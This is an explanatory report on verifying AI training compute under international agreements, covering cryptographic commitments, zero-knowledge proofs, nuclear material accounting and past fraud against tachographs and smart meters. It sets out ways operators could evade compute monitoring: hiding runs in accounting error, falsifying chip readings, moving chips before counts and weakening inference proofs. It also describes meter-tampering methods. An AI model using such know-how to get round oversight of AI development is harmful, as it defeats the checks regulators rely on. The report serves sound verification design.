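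Each chip signs its commitment and gives its count and random number only to the operator. The verifier multiplies the three signed commitments and gets 13. If the operator agrees to disclose the total, it sends 9 and 8, and the verifier checks that 2^9 × 3^8 also leaves a remainder of 13. According to *Performance Analysis of Secure and Private Billing Protocols for Smart Metering*, the sum of the random numbers reveals no more about each random number than the total reveals about each reading.

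Chip A's commitment of 4 doesn't reveal its count, because a count of 0 with the random number 3 would also give 4, and every other possible count has a matching random number too. An operator who could find such a match could lie about the count, and finding one is easy with numbers this small. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody knows a practical way to find a match without knowing which power of g equals h. Rival states would therefore have to choose g and h by a public method that doesn't let either side learn that power.

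### Proving that the total is below the limit

If the total is also secret, the operator can use a range proof, which shows that a hidden number lies between two limits. In the example, it works as follows:

1. The verifier divides 2^10 by the combined commitment. In this arithmetic the answer is 8, which is a commitment to the unused allowance, 10 − 9 = 1.
2. The operator writes the allowance as three binary digits, 001, and makes a commitment to each digit.
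3. It proves that each digit is either 0 or 1, without revealing which.
4. The verifier combines the digits' commitments, giving them weights of 4, 2 and 1, and checks that the result is 8.

Three binary digits can represent only the numbers 0 to 7. If the chips had done 12 units, the allowance would have been −2. Exponents in this small system start again at 0 after 10, so −2 is the same as 9. The operator could not have completed the proof, because 9 needs a fourth digit. In a real system, exponents can be as large as about 2^256, while a limit of 10^26 operations needs only 87 binary digits, so a negative allowance would become a number far too large to fit in those digits.

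The chips have to generate the commitments. If the operator generated them, it could commit to a negative count for one chip and cancel out another chip's work.

The extra work for each chip would be small. OWASP's *Engineering privacy-friendly computations* (2014) describes an electricity meter that prepares most of each commitment in advance, leaving about 32 multiplications for a 32-bit reading. A chip's yearly count would need about 75 bits, so it might take 75 multiplications. At 32 bytes each, commitments from 100,000 chips would total 3.2 MB.

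The verifier still has to know which chips worked on the same model. It could use network records to decide which commitments to multiply together, and would then learn how many chips a job used but not how heavily it used them.

### Masks that cancel out

Secure aggregation hides the counts in another way. Each pair of chips agrees on a secret number, called a mask, which one chip adds to its count and the other subtracts. Suppose the masks are 50 for A and B, 20 for A and C, and 70 for B and C, and everyone keeps only the last two digits of each result:

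A sends 3 + 50 + 20 = 73

B sends 2 − 50 + 70 = 22

C sends 4 − 20 − 70 = −86, which becomes 14

The collector adds 73, 22 and 14 to get 109, and keeps the last two digits, 09. Every mask has cancelled out, so the total is 9.

If chip C fails before reporting, the collector has 73 + 22 = 95, which still includes the two masks shared with C. Chips A and B can reveal those masks, 20 and 70, and the collector can subtract them to get 5, the correct total for A and B. But if C's message was only delayed, the collector can use the revealed masks to work out C's count when the message arrives. The usual solution is for each chip to add a second, private mask and give the other chips shares of the information needed to reconstruct it. The others then help remove a chip's pairwise masks if it dropped out or its private mask if it reported, but never both.

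Masks protect participants who don't trust the collector, but participants can still send the collector false figures. This is a serious problem when one operator controls all of them. The operator could change A's message from 73 to 70, which would lower the total to 6, and the verifier would not notice because 70 looks as random as 73. *ZKP-FedEval* (2025) makes the same general criticism, that secure aggregation does not check whether participants calculated their figures correctly. If each chip signed its message, the operator could not make this change. The chips would also have to work in smaller groups, because 100,000 chips form about 5 billion pairs.

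Commitments are much better for audits. They leave a fixed record that an auditor can check months later, and the auditor can ask the operator to reveal the count behind any one of them. A missing chip causes little trouble, because the verifier can itself add that chip's maximum possible count to the hidden total. Masks are more useful when several companies want a joint figure without showing one another their own. For example, three cloud providers could add up one customer's compute this way, if the verifier had other reasons to believe each provider's number.

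### A precedent in electricity bills

Researchers have worked out how to apply these methods to household electricity. A supplier that charges different prices at different times needs to know when a customer used power, but detailed readings can reveal when people are home, eat and pray. By 2010, privacy concerns had put the compulsory rollout of smart meters in the Netherlands at risk.

Rial and Danezis (2010), in *Privacy-Preserving Smart Metering*, proposed a way to prove the bill without revealing the readings:

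1. The meter makes commitments to each reading and its time. It signs them together with a serial number that goes up by one each time.
2. The customer's own computer or phone receives the readings and the random numbers. The supplier provides a signed price list.
3. At the end of the billing period, the customer's device calculates the price of each reading and makes a commitment to it. It also proves that the price follows the list.
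4. The supplier checks the signatures and proofs, and uses the serial numbers to make sure no reading is missing.
5. The supplier multiplies the price commitments and checks that the result matches the bill.

If the price depends only on the time of day, the customer doesn't need the proofs in the third step. The supplier can raise each commitment to the power of the price, which multiplies the hidden reading by that price. A compute meter could handle number formats in the same way. The verifier could weight 16-bit operations by 16 and 8-bit operations by 8 without seeing either count.

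Rial and Danezis kept the meter simple and did the calculations outside it. They criticized an earlier design for car insurance in which a secure meter calculated the bill itself. Such a meter would be larger, more expensive and harder to certify, and a change in prices could require a software update or an on-site visit. The same reasoning favours a chip that only counts, commits and signs.

Signing readings in batches keeps the extra data small. Microsoft's *Privacy-friendly smart metering* (2016), a guide for meter manufacturers, calculates that a signature adds 66.7% to the data sent for one day's readings but only 2.2% for a month's. A later model by Rial, Danezis and Kohlweiss lets one user receive readings from many meters, which is closer to the situation of an operator with thousands of chips.

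The scheme hides the readings only if the meter does not secretly leak information to the supplier. For example, if the chip used predictable random numbers, anyone who could predict them could work out its counts. Rial and Danezis also describe versions that protect customers from a meter designed to leak its readings, a protection that a Chinese operator with American chips would want.

The bill itself can also reveal something about what a customer was doing. *Differentially Private Billing with Rebates* (Danezis, Kohlweiss and Rial, 2016) studied how much a customer would have to add to a bill to hide this, and listed private computing clouds among the possible uses. An AI developer could similarly overstate its compute. This would be harmless under a simple threshold rule, but it would confuse an auditor trying to account for every operation.

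### Proving the training itself

A range proof is a simple kind of zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. In principle, a developer could use a larger zero-knowledge proof to show that a set of weights came from running a stated training procedure on particular data, while keeping the weights and data secret.

To do this, the developer has to express the whole computation as equations between whole numbers. It commits to the weights and the intermediate results, then answers random mathematical challenges that it would almost certainly fail if any equation were false. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains why this is slow. AI chips are designed for 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, while some proof systems use numbers about 256 bits long. The proof also has to cover every intermediate result. For one fine-tuning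 step (an update during further training of an existing model) with 7 billion parameters, the program allocated 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, and it fitted on an 80-gigabyte chip only by handling one layer at a time.

These are some recent results:

| System | What the proof covers | Model | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sable (2026) | Inference on 4,096 tokens | 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds |
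| FlashProve (2026) | Inference, in windows of 1,024 tokens | 401 billion parameters, 16 billion active | About 9 seconds per window, in batches of 24 |
| VeriLoRA | One fine-tuning step | 3 to 13 billion parameters | 122 to 249 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT (2026) | A finished model's score on 512 tokens | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds for the main operations |
| Kaizen (2024) | One training step | VGG-11, an image-recognition network | About 15 minutes |

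Inference proofs have improved quickly. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports a system that is 40 to 64 times faster per parameter and token than zkLLM, a leading system from 2024. Its proofs still take 41 to 50 times as long as the inference. They are also not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve in November. FlashProve hides the weights, but its proofs take 70 to 95 times as long as the inference, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). By default, each proof checks only one generated token.

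Both systems prove work done by an integer version of the model, so the provider has to run that version. Sable's integer version of a 32-billion-parameter model chose the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time.

Proofs of training are less advanced. VeriLoRA's proofs take about 1,000 times as long as the fine-tuning steps, even though this type of fine-tuning changes only a small set of added parameters. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports a faster time of 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step, but Xia and colleagues could not find the size of the model used. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) reports that an older system, zkDL, needed less than a second per step, but on a network with only 10 million parameters.

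Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 chips for 35 days, about enough to cross the European threshold. If a proof takes 1,000 times as long as the training, the same chips would need 96 years to prove the run. Even at 50 times, the ratio for the best inference proofs, they would need almost five years. Baker and colleagues estimated that proving training would take about 500,000 times as much work, which would take these chips 48,000 years. The estimates vary so widely because nobody has proved even one full training step of a frontier model.

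*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of the proving work by showing how well the finished model performs. The developer commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses some test texts, and the developer proves the model's score on them. The computation needed for the proof doesn't depend on the length of the training run. However, the proof doesn't show how much compute the run used, so it cannot be used to enforce a compute threshold.

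A developer could also prove only a random sample of steps. If proving a step took 1,000 times as much computation as running it, proving 100 steps out of a million would add 10% to the run's total computation. If 1% of the steps were false, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one of them.

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang proposed a detailed system of this type in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. The developer would publish hashes of intermediate results during training, keep copies of the weights and later prove the parts that the auditor chose. Network taps would record traffic between machines, because otherwise the developer could publish consistent hashes for a computation that never took place. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that, excluding the proofs themselves, this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training,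 mostly to make the chips' results exactly repeatable.

A usable prototype is estimated to take about three years. The design does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or runs across several data centres, so it would miss much of current frontier training. The estimate relies partly on tests with a 7-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs.

Even a valid proof may be weak evidence of how much work was done. Gong, Liu and Li (2026) found in *Hollow-LLM Attack* that a provider can satisfy some proofs of inference while doing much less computation than the declared model's size implies. A treaty should therefore not accept proofs of inference as an explanation for chip-hours without other evidence that the work was necessary.

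Like a re-run, a proof of training covers only the work the developer declares. For enforcing a threshold, a proved total of every chip's meter readings would be more useful and take less computation.

### A sealed processor instead

The operator could instead send its records to a sealed processor that does the sums and releases only a signed answer, such as "below the limit". The processor would work on the actual numbers, so it would be almost as fast as an ordinary computer. It could also do checks that would be awkward to express as a proof, such as comparing scheduler records with network traffic. The FlexHEG count, for example, travels from chip to chip, and in the version that Petrie and Aarne describe, a chip sometimes has to keep the higher of two counts. This is trivial for a processor that can read both counts, but doing it with additive commitments requires further proofs.

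The disadvantage is that both sides have to trust the processor. Someone who broke into it could read the operator's records and sign any answer. With commitments and range proofs, the verifier can check the arithmetic on its own computer, and the individual counts never leave the operator's control.

A sealed processor is a reasonable choice for a national regulator that already trusts the manufacturer and needs to run complicated checks. Rival states should prefer commitments for simple totals. They would still need to trust the part of each chip that counts and signs, but that part could be much smaller and easier to inspect than a processor that runs the whole audit.

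### When the readings are false

Like a tamper-evident log, these methods cannot correct a false reading. If the operator makes chip A's counter record 0 units instead of 3, the three commitments still combine correctly, and the operator can prove that the total is 6. A sealed processor would compute the same wrong total.

Hiding the readings also makes this harder to notice, because an auditor cannot look through them for a busy chip that reports no work. The auditor would have to ask the operator to reveal a few randomly chosen counts and check those against outside measurements.

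Private billing has the same weakness. Microsoft (2016) relies on tamper-evident hardware to ensure that the signed readings are correct. Electricity meters already have such hardware, but Kimpson and colleagues note that AI chips do not yet have a tamper-resistant way to read their counters. Without one, an operator could falsify the readings and still produce a valid proof of the wrong total.

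## What can AI auditing learn from nuclear material accounting?

A false meter reading is easier to notice if the auditor knows what all the readings should add up to. For decades, nuclear inspectors have compared how much plutonium a plant should contain with how much it does contain. AI auditors could draw up a similar balance for a fleet of chips by subtracting the computation the operator can account for from the computation the chips could have done. Experience at nuclear plants shows how far such a balance can be trusted.

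### Balancing a plant's books

The IAEA's safeguards glossary of 2022 describes the practice. Operators divide their plants into "material balance areas", where they can measure everything that enters or leaves and take stock of what is inside. Typically once a year, the operator measures the stock and inspectors check the result. The operator then calculates the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

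MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,950 kg and ends with 310 kg, its MUF is 40 kg.

If the plant only stored sealed fuel assemblies, which people can count, the MUF should be zero, and any other result would mean that something was wrong. A plant that handles plutonium as liquid or powder will almost always have some MUF, because no measurement is exact. Inspectors therefore compare the MUF with its standard error. If the errors in the four quantities are independent, they combine as follows:

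standard error = √(opening error² + receipts error² + shipments error² + closing error²)

If each quantity is measured with an error of 0.7%, receipts and shipments each contribute about 56 kg of error and the stocks only about 2 kg each, so the standard error of the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 79 kg. A MUF of 40 kg is well within the normal range.

The IAEA judges these figures against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium, this is 8 kg. The 40 kg in the example is statistically unremarkable, but it is enough for about five bombs.

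Inspectors also have to notice a theft in time. The IAEA estimates that turning plutonium metal into weapon components takes seven to ten days, pure plutonium compounds one to three weeks, and plutonium in spent fuel one to three months. According to *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, detection should take about as long as this conversion. A yearly balance is much too slow for separated plutonium, so inspectors make interim checks for an "abrupt" diversion, in which someone removes a significant quantity at once. The yearly balance is better suited to a "protracted" diversion, in which small thefts add up.

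### The weakness at large plants

Reprocessing plants extract plutonium from spent reactor fuel. The IAEA expects their balances to have a standard error of about 1%. For a plant that handles 8,000 kg a year:

0.01 × 8,000 kg = 80 kg, or ten significant quantities

Suppose inspectors set their alarm so that only 1% of honest balances would trigger it. The alarm would then sound only if the MUF exceeded 186 kg. If the operator secretly removed 8 kg, the chance of an alarm would rise from 1% to 1.3%. The operator would have to take 186 kg, enough for 23 bombs, before the inspectors had an even chance of noticing.

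The IAEA calls this "diversion into MUF." The operator does not have to falsify any records, and the IAEA acknowledges that the chance of detection is low at plants with very large stocks or throughputs. WISE, an anti-nuclear group, makes the same point about Japan's Rokkasho plant, which could separate about nine tonnes of plutonium a year at full capacity. WISE estimates that 1% of that would be enough for a weapon every four to six weeks.

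Closing the books more often helps detect abrupt diversion. The plant in the example handles 667 kg a month, so a 1% error is 6.7 kg, less than the significant quantity of 8 kg. But an operator who took 0.67 kg a month would still have 8 kg after a year. The standard error for the whole year would be 23 kg if the monthly errors were independent, but 80 kg again if they had a common cause, such as a badly calibrated tank. CNIC's *Data*, a campaign group's page on Japanese plutonium, also warns that annual MUFs below 8 kg can add up to more than 8 kg over several years.

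### The shortfall at Tokai

In January 2003 the Japanese government reported that its reprocessing plant at Tokai had extracted 206 kg less plutonium than expected since 1977. That was almost 26 significant quantities, compared with a total of 6.9 tonnes extracted. By April, according to The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003), the government had reduced the shortfall to 59 kg:

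| Explanation | Plutonium |
|---|---|
| Went into liquid waste | 106 kg |
| Decayed during storage | 29 kg |
| Probably stuck to discarded fuel tubes | 12 kg |
| Still unexplained | 59 kg |

The science ministry's *核燃料サイクル開発機構 東海再処理施設における計量管理の改善状況* (MEXT, 2003) shows that the 206 kg was not strictly a MUF, but the difference between the plutonium that reactor operators had calculated was in their spent fuel and the smaller amount Tokai measured after dissolving it. Most of the difference was plutonium that had bypassed the measuring tank, in residue washed from the plant's filters straight into the waste tanks. The ministry considered the remaining 59 kg, about 0.9% of the plutonium processed, reasonable given measurement and calculation errors.

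That is a fair statistical judgement, but 59 kg is still more than seven significant quantities. The investigation was also slow. According to UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*, Japan agreed in 1996 to let the IAEA sample the waste tanks, and by 1998 the samples had shown that the operator's figures were wrong. The ministry admitted that the correction had taken too long.

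Tokai had lost track of plutonium before. WISE's *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994) reports that officials found 70 kg (154 pounds) of it as dust inside 17 glove boxes on a fuel production line. In both cases, investigators could explain missing material years later because it still existed and they could measure it.

### Why inspectors also use seals and cameras

A balance with 59 kg unexplained could not rule out theft. The ministry's report says the IAEA concluded that nobody had diverted plutonium partly because of seals or surveillance, inspections, and checks for undeclared activity.

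An unbroken seal shows that nobody has opened a container since the last measurement, so inspectors do not have to measure its contents again. The IAEA's electronic seals monitor a loop, such as a fibre-optic cable, and log every opening. Cameras record what happens when inspectors are away. If a seal is broken, the IAEA measures the contents to check for theft, because a broken seal alone does not prove it.

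Inspectors can also use measurements to catch operators who falsify their records. If someone empties a container but the records still list it as full, the books will balance until an inspector checks that container. Nuclear Engineering International puts the uncertainty at 1% to 10% for radiation measurements that inspectors can make without taking samples, and at 0.1% to 1% for laboratory analysis.

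None of this covers material the inspectors don't know about. In the 1990s, after undeclared material and activities were found in some countries with full safeguards agreements, the IAEA began to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct. This led to a stronger model agreement in 1997.

### A balance for a fleet of chips

The equivalent balance for AI chips is:

unexplained compute = capacity of known chips − declared work − verified idle time

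Baker and colleagues call this comparison "compute accounting". According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, the operator has to show that too few chip-hours remain for a violation.

Take 100,000 H100s, each with a peak rate of 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. In a year they could do:

100,000 × (989 × 10^12) × 31,536,000 ≈ 3.12 × 10^27 operations

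If 1% of this computing capacity were unexplained, it could perform up to 3.1 × 10^25 operations, three times the European threshold of 10^25. Even at a realistic 40% utilization, a hidden run could perform 1.2 × 10^25 operations in that time.

Declared work also has to be converted into capacity. At 40% utilization, every operation uses up the time in which the chip could have done two and a half. If the operator declares 10^27 operations and the verifier confirms that the chips were idle 15% of the time, the balance looks like this:

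| | Operations |
|---|---|
| Capacity | 3.12 × 10^27 |
| Declared work, at 40% utilization | −2.50 × 10^27 |
| Verified idle time | −0.47 × 10^27 |
| Unexplained | 0.15 × 10^27 |

The unexplained part is 15 times the European threshold, but it depends heavily on the utilization figure. If utilization were actually 41%, the declared work would account for 2.44 × 10^27 FLOP, and the unexplained part would grow by 6 × 10^25 FLOP. An error of one percentage point could therefore hide six runs at the threshold.

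A regulator could treat its threshold as the significant quantity. Suppose the balance has a standard error of 1% of capacity, and the alarm is set so that 1% of honest operators trigger it. If an operator hid 10^25 operations, the European threshold, at the chips' peak rate, the chance of an alarm would be about 2%. At 40% utilization the same work would take up more capacity, and the chance would rise to 6%. For a hidden run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in California and New York, the chance would be at least 81%. Fleet accounting with 1% accuracy would therefore help enforce the American threshold but be of little use for the European one.

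Auditors would also have to complete the balance quickly. At 40% utilization, all 100,000 chips together could reach 10^25 operations in three days, while 1,000 of them would need almost ten months. A yearly balance might help against the slow run, but it would usually reveal the fast one far too late, because an operator can copy and use a model as soon as training ends, whereas a plutonium thief still has to make a weapon.

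Dividing the fleet into balance areas would help detect a training run concentrated in one area. If the chips were spread evenly over 100 buildings, a run of 10^25 operations in one building would use at least a third of that building's yearly capacity. A run spread over all 100 could use as little as 0.3% of each building's capacity, although the operator would need a training method that works across sites. The IAEA's rules also allow a special balance area around a commercially sensitive process. A developer could similarly keep its research code private while the verifier counted the chips and monitored the links around them.

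The IAEA's list of ways to hide a diversion also translates well:

| With nuclear material | With compute | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Let a theft disappear in the measurement error | Hide a run in the uncertainty about utilization | Make the balance more accurate |
| List an emptied container as full | Declare work that never ran | Measure the container, or re-run the work |
| Overstate waste and losses | Overstate idle time and breakdowns | Check each claim when the operator makes it |
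| Borrow material from another plant for an inspection | Move chips between sites before a count | Seal the items, or count all sites at once |
| Replace fuel with dummies | Replace servers with non-working replicas | Test what is there |

### Where the comparison fails

Chips themselves suit nuclear methods well. They are separate objects with serial numbers, so a count should come out exactly right. The IAEA also has a formula for how many items to check:

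sample = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

Here N is the number of items, D is the number that would have to be missing or false, and β is the acceptable chance of finding none of them. In a year, 321 H100s could do 10^25 operations at their peak rate. If 321 chips were missing out of 100,000, inspectors would need to check 715 of the 100,000 to have a 90% chance of finding at least one missing chip. This is close to the 771 inspections a year in Shavit's design, which used similar assumptions.

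Unlike nuclear processing, computation leaves no material that inspectors can measure later. At Tokai, inspectors could sample old waste tanks and find plutonium that the operator had failed to measure. If a chip's log for last March is missing, nothing in the chip shows how much arithmetic it did. A saved model is the product of past computation, but nobody can determine from the model how much computation was done. Re-running the computation is the closest substitute, but it works only for declared work.

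Operators cannot stockpile unused chip-hours for later use. This also means that verifiers cannot measure them later, as they can with unused plutonium in storage. They have to confirm that a chip is idle at the time, for example with a seal on its power cable.

Nuclear inspectors can also wipe surfaces and analyse the dust for traces of past activity. Ansari compares monitoring a data centre's power to this environmental sampling. The comparison is loose, because power meters are a poor guide to the amount of computation and cannot detect anything that happened before they were installed.

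Finally, better software reduces the compute needed for a given result, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb depends on physics and weapon design. If the compute needed to train a model of a given ability halved every year, a run that takes 10^25 operations today would take 1.25 × 10^24 in three years. The 1% error in the fleet's balance could then hide 25 such runs instead of three. A "significant quantity" of compute would need regular revision, and people disagree about whether to raise or lower it. Ansari notes that Erben and colleagues recommend raising the European threshold to 10^26 because the largest training runs keep growing.

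### The argument over the nuclear model

Supporters of the nuclear model point to similarities in the supply chain. Ansari writes that nuclear material and advanced chips both have civilian and military uses, are expensive to produce, can be counted or measured, and come from few suppliers. Baker and colleagues add that compute is easier to account for than data, algorithms or researchers, because AI chips are specialized and take up a lot of space. Ansari also quotes Baker's earlier view that, with preparation, the difficulties could fall to levels "successfully managed in nuclear arms control".

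AI auditors could easily copy some of the IAEA's practices. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors read instruments on site under the owner's supervision, and that owners be allowed to open a random sample to look for hidden functions.

Ansari argues for tamper-evident hardware, rather than perfectly secure hardware, based on what attackers could realistically do. A company trying to avoid reporting rules would mostly attack a chip's software, which existing security features can make difficult. A state could open chips and edit their circuits with an ion beam, but doing this to thousands of chips would be hugely expensive and would leave traces. Ansari considers hidden flaws added during design or manufacture a more serious threat, because one could affect every chip in a production run.

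This argument is convincing for keeping track of chips but weaker for metering them. An inspector who finds a broken seal on a plutonium container can measure the contents to check whether anything is missing, but cannot measure the work done by a chip that someone has opened. The verifier can only assume that the chip ran at its peak rate, and 321 such chips would reach the European threshold in a year. A treaty that relied on tamper-evident meters would need a strict limit on the number of damaged meters.

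Critics doubt that compute is the right thing to count. Ansari cites Hooker, who calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", and Mueller, who argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that controlling it would require total control of the world's computing infrastructure. Mueller's objection is too strong for today's largest training runs, which still need many thousands of specialized chips. It would be much more persuasive if developers could train equally capable models on scattered, ordinary hardware.

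Ansari favours the IAEA's approach but concedes that border detectors can pick up radioactive material but not chips, that the IAEA depends on its members' consent, and that nuclear safeguards took decades to build. Chip governance may have less time. Requiring meters is possible because chipmaking is concentrated in a few companies, and Ansari estimates that this concentration could erode between about 2032 and 2036. If developing and deploying such hardware takes as long as CNAS estimated, even a programme started in 2026 might finish too late.

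## How have legally required recorders been cheated?

Nuclear inspectors deal mostly with states, so tachographs and electricity meters are closer precedents for metering a company's chips. Ordinary businesses have to use them and often gain from a false reading. Metering machines is older than computing. James Watt licensed his steam-engine patents using a sealed counter of an engine's revolutions, which his inspectors read to calculate royalties, according to Anderson's *Monitoring and Metering* (2020). Ross Anderson was a Cambridge security researcher who advised the British government on tachographs.

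### How a digital tachograph works

European Union rules normally limit truck drivers to nine hours of driving a day, with a 45-minute break after four and a half hours. A tachograph records whether they comply. Older ones draw the truck's speed on a paper chart that turns once a day. New trucks have had digital ones since 2006, with five main parts:

| Part | Where it is, or who holds it | What it does |
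|---|---|---|
| Motion sensor | In the gearbox | Sends encrypted pulses as the truck moves |
| Vehicle unit | In the cab | Turns the pulses into speed, distance and driving time, and keeps a year of drivers' hours |
| Driver card | The driver | Identifies the driver and stores the last 28 days |
| Workshop card | Approved mechanics | Calibrates the vehicle unit and pairs it with a new sensor |
| Control card | Police and inspectors | Reads the records |

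The sensor and the vehicle unit need a shared key. A new vehicle unit accepts a key from the first sensor that sends it one, and then ignores all other sensors. If the sensor fails, a mechanic uses a workshop card to erase the key so that the unit will accept a replacement. The unit permanently logs each change of sensor, because frequent changes would be suspicious. In one model, however, the log used the same code for a new sensor and a power cut.

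### Frauds from the paper era

Anderson had studied the plans for digital tachographs in 1998. His report, *On the Security of Digital Tachographs*, drew on a survey of 1,060 British convictions for offences with the older paper-chart instruments:

| Type of fraud | Share of 854 driver convictions | Share of 206 operator convictions |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural tricks, such as hiding or swapping charts | 68% | 71% |
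| Interfering with the instrument's power or signals | 25% | 21% |
| Tampering with the instrument itself | 5% | 7% |
| Radio-controlled devices and similar | Under 1% | Under 1% |

One very common trick was "ghosting". A truck takes about ten hours to travel the 800 km between Dundee and Southampton, too long for one driver to do every day. Two drivers would set out from opposite ends, meet halfway at Penrith, swap trucks, put in fresh tachograph charts and drive home. If the police stopped one of them, he showed only one of his two charts for each day, as if he had spent every other night in Penrith. The charts he showed were all genuine. A developer who splits a training run between two cloud providers and shows an auditor only one provider's records would be doing much the same.

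Interfering with the signals took little skill. Unscrewing the gearbox sensor by about 2 mm stopped the pulses, so the truck appeared to be parked. A wire and lead seal was supposed to prevent this, but some drivers bribed fitters to wind the wire the wrong way, so it loosened instead of breaking. Other drivers replaced the tachograph's fuse with a blown one. One manufacturer put the anti-lock brakes on the same fuse to discourage this, but many drivers still did it.

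An earlier upgrade to tachographs had also made cheating worse. Early tachographs took their reading from a rotating cable, which was likely to break if someone jammed it. After manufacturers switched to electrical pulses, convictions for tampering with the supply rose tenfold.

Anderson warned that digital tachographs would not stop ghosting, because a company could run one old truck with charts and one new truck with cards. He also expected the loss of the paper chart's detailed speed trace to hurt enforcement, since inspectors used it to spot suspicious journeys. In 2020, he judged that the change to digital had not been an improvement overall.

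### Sensors, cards and workshops

Encrypting the pulses was meant to defeat a device that drivers hid in the cable and controlled with a key fob. Its makers responded with a box that imitates a gearbox. The driver moves the genuine sensor into the box, where electromagnets make it register less movement than the truck's real gearbox would. The sensor then correctly encrypts the false pulses. The EU banned such devices in 2009 and required a second motion sensor in vehicles registered from 2012. Some drivers used magnets to interfere with the recorder. Commercial Motor, a British trade magazine, reported in 2010 that manufacturers could not eliminate this interference within the design the European Commission had imposed.

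Drivers also borrow cards from friends who seldom need them, or get a second card by using an address in another country. The EU set up a database to catch duplicates, but it works poorly when, for example, a driver omits a middle name in one country. Commercial Motor's *Beating the fraudsters* describes a proposal to merge the driver card with the driving licence, which people would probably be more reluctant to lend.

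A driver can also destroy a card with an electric current and then legally drive for 15 days while waiting for a replacement. Static electricity destroys perhaps 1% of cards a year, so prosecutors have trouble proving that any one failure was deliberate.

Dishonest workshops can do more damage than dishonest drivers. If a mechanic uses a workshop card to turn a vehicle unit's clock back from 10 July to 8 July, the entries for 9 and 10 July become unreadable. Britain checks mechanics' criminal records before giving them cards, but the owners of dishonest firms set up new firms. The European Commission (2011) assessed the whole tachograph system and listed fraudulent or negligent workshops among its weak points, along with seals, encryption and the misuse of driver cards.

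### What inspectors find

The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2024) covers checks in 2021 and 2022. Inspectors stopped 3.56 million vehicles at the roadside and found 2.11 offences per 100 working days checked, compared with 3.81 at company premises. The accompanying *Social rules in road transport* (2024) attributes 6% of the roadside offences to manipulation or misuse of the tachograph, which is about one case per 800 working days checked.

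That figure is a poor guide to how often drivers cheat. Slovenia's roadside offence rate rose from 2.69 to 44.67 per 100 working days in two years, while Bulgaria's was 0.24, and drivers' behaviour is unlikely to vary that much. Manipulation and misuse made up 39% of Malta's roadside offences, but Malta stopped only 22 vehicles. The Dutch share was 35%, but the Netherlands found few roadside offences of any kind, so its rate of manipulation and misuse per working day was less than twice the EU average.

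The detection rate also depends on which trucks inspectors choose. European Union law requires checks to cover a "large and representative cross-section" of drivers and vehicles, but in practice inspectors may follow up suspicions. British police, for example, compare a sample of recorded journeys with number-plate camera data and look more closely at companies whose records don't match. Following up suspicions makes the detection rate higher than it would be for randomly chosen trucks. The choice of companies may also explain part of the higher rate at company premises, from which the Commission concludes that checks there are more efficient.

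Conviction figures are likely to undercount well-hidden devices. Only six of the 1,060 British convictions involved radio-controlled devices, although police intelligence suggested that their use was becoming widespread. If an officer stopped a speeding truck and couldn't find the device, a conviction was difficult because the sealed tachograph's record contradicted the radar reading. Well-informed people in Britain told Anderson that perhaps 5% to 10% of drivers were persistent offenders and that about half offended occasionally.

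The largest category of offences in the Commission's figures, 27% of the total, involves driving-time records, which are often missing. Between the last two reporting periods, the number of officers trained to analyse these records fell from 20,058 to 17,081, and the amount of equipment for analysing them fell by over a third.

Changing the law helped in Britain. Foreign drivers often ignored orders to appear in court months later, so from March 2018 officers could fine drivers at the roadside for past offences that showed up in the records. The number of fines rose almost tenfold.

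### The smart tachograph

Vehicles registered since June 2019 need a "smart" tachograph, which uses satellite navigation to record the truck's position at the start and end of a journey and every three hours in between. Inspectors can read some of its data by radio while the truck is moving. The second version, compulsory in new vehicles since August 2023, also records border crossings and the places where the driver loads or unloads.

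Satellite positions provide a check that doesn't depend on the gearbox. If two positions are 300 km apart but the motion sensor recorded only 200 km between them, someone has probably interfered with the sensor. But Anderson describes an attack that rebroadcasts satellite signals from another place, so that the receiver calculates the wrong position, and notes that cheap radio equipment is making this easier.

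The Commission's figures cannot show whether the smart tachograph has reduced fraud. Only 2% of the vehicles that inspectors stopped in 2021 and 2022 had one, and all of those had the first version.

### Rigged electricity meters

In 2009 a Puerto Rican electricity company asked the FBI for help with widespread theft. KrebsOnSecurity (2012) published details from the FBI's May 2010 bulletin, which it described as the first known report of criminals compromising smart meters. The FBI believed that former employees of the meter manufacturer and employees of the electricity company were altering meters for cash and training others to do it. They charged $300 to $1,000 for a household meter and about $3,000 for a commercial one.

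People changed how the electricity meters recorded consumption without opening them. They used a $400 converter to connect a laptop to the meter's optical port, which was meant for technicians, and changed the settings with software from the internet. Some customers instead used a strong magnet to stop the meter while the air conditioning ran at night, then removed it before an inspector might visit.

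An altered meter typically cut the bill by 50% to 75%. It still sent in readings, so it seemed to be working normally. The company discovered the problem when it spot-checked meters and found that about 10% of them had been altered. The FBI estimated that losses could reach $400 million a year.

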